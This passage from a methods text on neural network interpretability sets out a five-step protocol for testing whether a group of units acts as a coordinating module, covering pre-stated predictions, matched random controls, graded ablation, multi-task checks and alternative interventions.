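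Groups of components that matter mainly in combination are difficult to find without some idea of where to look. Mixtral's 256 experts form 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. Similar activity, similar effects or strong links between components can suggest which groups to test. Wang's communication map suggested a community of 30 attention heads, which had little effect individually but a large effect together.

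An intervention may also put the network into a state that never normally occurs. Exactly one H unit is on in every trial, but setting R to zero leaves two H units at ½. Patching only the r·s direction of H can set a unit's activity to −½, which the unit could never produce itself. Resampling a whole module avoids impossible activity within that module, but its combination with other modules may still be unusual. This problem particularly affects Shapley values, because many of the combinations they average over have most of the network missing.

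### A test protocol

The following steps would make a test of a candidate coordinating module harder to pass by accident:

1. **State the predictions before intervening.** They should cover the tasks that will suffer, the tasks that will not, and the result that would count against the module. For H, the prediction is that changing either r or s in its activity will change the response. A general prediction that accuracy will fall is too weak, since R and S would also satisfy it.

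2. **Compare the module with matched random ones.** The controls should have the same number of units, come from the same layers, and have similar levels of activity. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* is a case where the contrast with random units was large: *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons changed between 22% and 59% of part-of-speech labels, while random neurons changed less than 5%. The number of draws matters as well. If the candidate does more harm than all of k random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so a single model needs at least 19 sets to reach 0.05. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three per model and Jamaa and colleagues used 15, although both could also combine evidence across models.

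3. **Remove the module gradually.** The analyst can increase the share of units removed, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did from 0.125% to 1%, or reduce the module's activity in steps. It is important to record the strength of the response as well as accuracy. Multiplying H's activity by 0.1 shrinks O to a tenth of its size, but accuracy stays at 100%.

4. **Test several tasks, including simpler ones that use the same inputs.** Suppose the constructed network also had to report r alone and s alone, using direct connections from R and S. Removing R or S would then impair two of the three tasks, while removing H would impair only the one that combines them. If removing a module damages every task, the analyst should suspect general disruption before coordination.

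5. **Repeat the test with another kind of intervention.** If zero and mean ablation disagree, the module may supply a constant signal, or its absence may trigger a backup. If neither has an effect, the analyst should remove the module together with others that have similar activity or links before concluding that the network does not need it.
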